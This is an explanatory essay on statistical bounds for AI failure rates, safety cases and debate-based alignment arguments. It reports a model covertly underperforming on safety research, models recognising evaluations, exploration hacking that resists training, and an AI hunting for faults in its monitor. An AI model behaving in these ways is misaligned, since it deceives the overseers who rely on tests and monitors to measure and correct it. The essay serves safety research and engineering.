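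One approach, importance sampling, picks inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimated rate to account for this. Suppose a system fails only when nine independent conditions all hold, and each normally holds 10% of the time. Failures then occur once in a billion inputs. If testers instead generate inputs in which each condition holds 90% of the time, about 39% of the tests will fail. Each failing input is (0.9/0.1)⁹, or about 387 million, times as common in the test as in ordinary use. Dividing 39% by 387 million gives the true rate of one in a billion, and a thousand tests are enough to estimate it well.

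However, the testers must know which kinds of situation are likely to cause failures. If the system also fails in an unrelated situation that their altered inputs rarely include, they will probably miss it, and their estimate will be too low.

The other approach fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the network and extrapolates to the values that would produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and that both beat ordinary random sampling. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center set itself the more ambitious goal of estimating such quantities from a network's structure at least as accurately as sampling could with the same computing power.

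Wu and Hilton's methods estimate the failure rate but don't put an upper limit on it with a stated confidence. They also need the exact probability of each input. Those probabilities are easy to calculate for random strings of tokens, but nobody knows them for everything people will ask a general assistant.

### When tests do not resemble use

All these methods need some connection between the test cases and the cases the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative, and that the same software can be much more reliable in one environment than in another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

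Testers can allow for a limited distribution shift. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in the tests, so n clean trials support a limit of 3w/n. For example, 3 million clean trials support a limit of one in a million if every kind of input is as common in use as in the tests. If some inputs could become 1,000 times as common, the limit rises to one in 1,000. If people start to use the system for a kind of input that nobody tested, w is infinite and the tests support no limit. This is a particular problem for general systems, which people value partly for coping with tasks that nobody anticipated.

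Some AI systems also behave differently depending on how a task is described. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause.

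A tester who used only the second description would have overestimated the model's success rate on the safety tasks by about 60%. OpenAI said the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. Testers can count an open refusal as an abstention, but they may mistake deliberately poor work for a lack of ability. The same mistake in a test for dangerous abilities could make a model seem less capable than it is.

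A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which would make clean results much weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI's system card for its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. This does not prove that the model behaved better as a result.

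Suppose a system recognises 99% of tests and never fails in those, but fails at the same unknown rate in the other 1% as in ordinary use. Only one trial in 100 provides information about ordinary use, so n trials without a failure support an upper limit on that rate of 300/n instead of 3/n. After 3 million such trials, the limit is one in 10,000 rather than one in a million. If the system recognises every test, no number of trials without a failure supports any limit.

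More tests of the same kind can't solve this problem, because the testers don't know what share of them the system recognises as tests. They could instead monitor a random sample of ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. But monitoring reveals only the failures the monitors catch, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance.

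## Safety cases that argue for a bound

People have to decide whether to use a system even when nobody can prove it free of errors and tests can only put a bound on its likely failure rate. In several dangerous industries, the operator must write a document, called a safety case, explaining why they think a system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition, under which a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

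Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to sort the accounts department's files for a year. The claim might be that the assistant will wrongly delete at most one file in every million it handles. The evidence is a test in which it sorted 3 million files and deleted none wrongly. The argument is that, by the rule of three, such a test supports that limit with 95% confidence. The assumptions include that the test files resemble the department's own and that the testers would have noticed every wrong deletion. The context is this assistant, this department and this year. If the company updates the assistant or lends it to the legal department, it needs a new argument.

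### Tolerable risk in older industries

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, a 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in England led to the UK's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. It extended them to offshore oil and gas in 1992, and to railway operators in 1994, as it privatised the railways.

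None of these industries aims for zero risk. *Safety cases: success or failure?* points out that absolute safety is probably possible only if society gives up hazardous activities, much as a system can avoid all errors by never answering. British regulation requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Someone must then take responsibility for the risk that remains.

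Aviation authorities set a stricter standard for catastrophic failures, which must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operating life of an aircraft type. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains how this leads to the figure of one failure per billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures to prevent. At one per billion hours, each has about a 1% chance of happening during the fleet's lifetime, but the expected number across all 100 is still about one.

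### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to the most advanced AI systems. It defines a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including the AI models, other software and the people involved. It then lists specific unacceptable outcomes, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Next, it divides the system into subsystems and estimates the risk that one of them causes an unacceptable outcome alone. Finally, it estimates the risk that several do so together.

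Clymer and colleagues compare the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant, a control argument is like saying that the robber is in jail, and a trustworthiness argument is like saying that this robber doesn't steal. A deference argument is like relying on the head of the security service, who says the diamond is secure. The head of security stands for another AI system whose judgement people have reason to trust.

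Developers can already make inability arguments. They choose harmless tasks that any system capable of causing a particular disaster could also do, then train their system on examples of people doing those tasks. If the system still fails by a wide margin, it probably couldn't cause the disaster either. But a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, so this argument gets weaker as a system approaches general competence.

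A trustworthiness argument has to cover situations that nobody has tested. Clymer and colleagues see a fundamental barrier to showing that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely. They therefore focus on designs in which several systems would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe. Systems could still fail together, for example because they share training data or because all of them are waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, so the developer must show that this is unlikely.

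Researchers have since written more detailed examples. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which allows for an acceptable level of risk.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think most of this research starts too late. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers make throughout their design, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. Safety cases for frontier AI, by contrast, mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*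 that developers do not give companies that build products on these models a safety case for the underlying model.

### When a low error rate is enough

Suppose an AI system takes a billion actions a year and errs on one in a million, or about 1,000 a year. If each error costs £10 to fix, the total is £10,000, which is a small price for so much work. If each error kills someone, the same error rate means about 1,000 deaths a year.

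Most systems are somewhere in between. Suppose 1,000 of the billion actions are dangerous, meaning that an error on any of them would be a catastrophe. If errors fall at random, each dangerous action has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, and the chance of a catastrophe in a year is about 0.1%. But a system that gets all 1,000 dangerous actions wrong and everything else right also has an error rate of one in a million.

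Errors could cluster like this because dangerous situations are unusual and the training data contain few examples of them. An attacker or an AI system with harmful goals could also seek out the inputs on which errors do the most harm. A developer who can't rule out such clustering needs a separate bound for the dangerous actions. If all billion actions were dangerous, keeping the annual risk of catastrophe to 1% would require an error rate of at most one in 100 billion. Testers would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to support that limit with 95% confidence.

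The risk also depends on how people respond to near misses. Suppose copies of an AI system make 100 attempts at something catastrophic, each with a 1% chance of success. If nobody reacts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the developer notices the first failed attempt and shuts down every copy, the chance is 1%. Clymer and colleagues therefore reject the usual formula for independent risks here.

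Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can matter, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

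ρ × k × √T.

With 100 times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times as high, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth.

This limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage that could happen before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If a single action could destroy a city, ρ is enormous and retraining comes too late. Such a situation is high-stakes, like the traps that a learning agent cannot leave. Christiano also concedes that limits of this form have been proved only for simpler kinds of learning problem than training a neural network. Even low-stakes decisions can be dangerous together if conditions get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

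### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes idea to a system slightly more capable than people. The system does AI research inside the company that built it, and the main danger is that it sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. It works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

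People may be unable to judge such a paper, so the developers train the system through debates between two copies of it. One copy, Alice, breaks an answer into smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a question a person could judge. A model that imitates human judges decides that question, and the developers reward the two copies based on its decision.

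The safety case makes four main claims.

| Claim | Type of claim | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | Convergence | The debaters may have held back during training |
| 2. With that play, at most a share ε′ of answers are wrong | Error rate | Human judges may share biases |
| 3. In use, the share of wrong answers stays below a slightly higher limit, ε | Error rate | Retraining cannot undo a catastrophe |
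| 4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Limit on harm | Errors may be coordinated |

Buhl and colleagues call the overall approach an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning an argument that a system which performs well enough in training must be approximately aligned with what its developers want. The argument depends on the first two claims. Even if both are true, some errors are still possible, so the result is a bound on errors.

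Claim 1 is that the debaters have reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy. Developers can see that scores have stopped improving, but this may have another cause. Suppose Bob could expose one of Alice's false answers but never raises the objection in training. Training can reinforce only what a model does, so Bob never learns to raise it, and the scores level off as they would at equilibrium. This is called exploration hacking. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained models to hold back in this way and found that the models could resist later training.

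The safety case therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models are not missing out on large rewards by leaving strategies untried. Without it, a proof about best play might not apply to the trained system. One idea is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust exploration guarantee, but they are optimistic, partly because developers would only need to show that the models are pursuing the reward, not define or detect scheming.

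Claim 2 compares the debate with an imaginary process that would take far too long to run, in which a judge is consulted about every possible argument and counterargument. The claim needs a proof that best play in the debate gives almost the same answers as this process, and other evidence that the process is usually right. Training can average out judges' random mistakes, but not a bias that they all share. Alice could also win with a false argument whose flaw neither debater has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues hope that a new form of debate prevents this, though the new form gives no answer when small changes in Bob's estimates would change the result.

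For claim 3, the developers keep holding debates about the system's actions while it is in use and retrain it on the results. If the kinds of task change, the error rate may rise for a while before training brings it down again.

Claim 4 rests on a calculation in which Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, then ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in each run and errs on 0.1% of them, an average of ten errors. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in a given run is less than one in 10¹⁸. If sabotage takes only five, the chance is about 97%.

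The first result depends heavily on the errors being independent. A system that made 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others would also average ten errors a run, but it would sabotage 20% of its runs. Retraining would correct this only if the debates detected the errors, and the errors that remain after training are likely to be ones that debates miss.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They also accept that claims 3 and 4 fail in high-stakes settings, where the system could behave well until a single action was enough to cause serious harm. They hope that a system in a low-stakes setting could do some of the research needed to make later, high-stakes systems safe.

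### Combining a proof with a failure rate

A proof can strengthen a bound even if it covers only part of a system. Littlewood and Rushby discuss Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is much simpler and uses no software. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own, so the danger is that both fail on the same demand.

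Engineers can't simply multiply the two systems' failure rates, because both may fail on the same difficult demands, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Littlewood and Rushby instead ask how likely the simple system is to have any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. If it has none, they call it perfect. If it has one, they assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the primary system does. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most

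P(primary fails) × P(secondary is imperfect) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because, if we know both, the primary system's failure on this demand is independent of whether the secondary is imperfect. Whether the secondary has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so learning that the primary has failed does not change the probability that the secondary is imperfect.

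In practice, people have to estimate both probabilities, and the estimates may be linked. If the primary system fails in a test, engineers may suspect that they misunderstood the requirements for both systems. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper in this line of research, confirms that an assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities will not be independent. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability C that some shared problem makes both systems fail. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which raises the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

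The possibility of perfection matters even more over a long period, as it did for the engineers who were 90% sure that a program had no faults. Ignoring shared problems, the combined system has at most about a 1% chance of failing through a design fault over a million demands, whereas a system that failed at random once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly fail at least once.

Developers could pair a general AI system with a simple, formally verified monitor in the same way. But suppose the AI system looks for faults in the monitor and misbehaves only when it finds one. Its failures then depend on whether the monitor is imperfect, which breaks the independence condition. The only bound left is the 10⁻² chance that the monitor has a fault.

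A working monitor may also be useless if the rest of the system doesn't act on its alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfers kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check the safety of the whole system, such as whether each engine has enough fuel, instead of whether each component meets its own requirements.

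### Doubts about the argument itself

Suppose a safety case claims a failure rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is wrong. The overall probability of failure is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × q,

where q is the failure rate if the argument is wrong. If q is one in 1,000, the total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Even if q is one in a million, the total is 11 times the claimed rate. Replacing the claim of one in a billion with one in a trillion would make little difference in either case. British assessors often refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because they expect some doubts of this kind to remain.

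Barrett and colleagues distinguish the strength of a claim from confidence in it. A developer could make the strong claim that a model poses no cyber risk, or the weaker claim that the probability of serious harm is below some limit. People can often be more confident in the weaker claim.

They examined a small part of the cyber safety case in which seven things must all be true. If the seven are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each. They consider this extremely difficult to achieve, and the full safety case has many more parts. The method can also be too pessimistic, because adding steps to make an argument more thorough lowers its score. Separate arguments for the same claim raise confidence in it. If each of two arguments has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong.

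Developers who write a safety case want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders look for flaws. In one example, external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident.

A safety case can miss a serious danger. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, described pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage and a history of fuel leaks since the 1970s. He said that a safety case recently prepared by an outside contractor had "produced a large amount of paper", but it missed the danger.

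Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus on how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to write a risk case for each advanced AI system, so that regulators can compare it with the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. They think a good safety case should already record the search for dangers from the start of development.

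### Whether more capable systems need proof

Some researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro, argue that only proof is enough for AI systems more capable than people. Such a system might seek out situations where an error would do the most harm, recognise tests, or deliberately underperform during training, and any of these could invalidate a bound. A proof would cover every input in its range.

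Others reply that a demand for proof would restrict AI to narrow tasks. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large, general-purpose networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. AI agents have verified xv6, which weakens those doubts but doesn't help with tasks that have no precise specification. A developer who must supply a proof may prove something much easier, such as that the system never uses a particular command. The public may then believe that the system is safe in general.

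Those who insist on proof are right that a low average error rate is not enough when a single error would be irreversible and the system might be looking for a chance to make it. But if a high-stakes task has no precise specification, the developer can't prove the system safe either, and should lower the stakes or leave the task to people. When errors are small, scattered and easy to correct, requiring proof would rule out a lot of useful work for little extra safety.

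### What the law requires

Current AI laws require developers to manage risk, but don't require them to guarantee that their systems never err. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers choose their own thresholds for deciding when a model could pose such a risk.

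New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The stricter version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it would still have permitted a reasonable risk.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". For AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, the remaining risk must be acceptable. The instructions for these systems must also state their level of accuracy, which implies that they are expected to make some errors.

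The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable systemic risk, include a safety margin, and explain in a report why each model meets the criteria. They also agree not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

None of these rules sets a maximum failure rate like aviation's one failure per billion hours. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier AI had no standard matching the amount of safety work to the level of risk, so developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough.
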